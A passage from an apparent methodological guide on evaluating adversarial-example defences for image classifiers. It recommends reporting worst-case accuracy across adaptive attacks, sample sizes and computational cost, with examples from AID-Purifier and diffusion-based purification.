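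7. Report the worst case and the cost. Count an image as lost if any of the attacks succeeds on it, and give the number of images, since a gain of one or two points on a few hundred means little. An attack designed for the defence should do at least as much damage as one that ignores it. When it does less, as in the original tests of AID-Purifier and of Mao and colleagues' defence, the attack needs more work. Running time belongs beside accuracy because a defence that takes 40 or 400 times as long competes with everything else that the same computation could provide, including a larger adversarially trained network. Exact attacks are expensive too. Du and colleagues needed nine days for one experiment on continuous diffusion, using a workstation with three 12-gigabyte cards, or about 18 minutes per image. An attack that used fewer denoising steps took about four minutes per image and left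 50.59% accuracy on the same images, so it can serve as a first screen but not as the final test.
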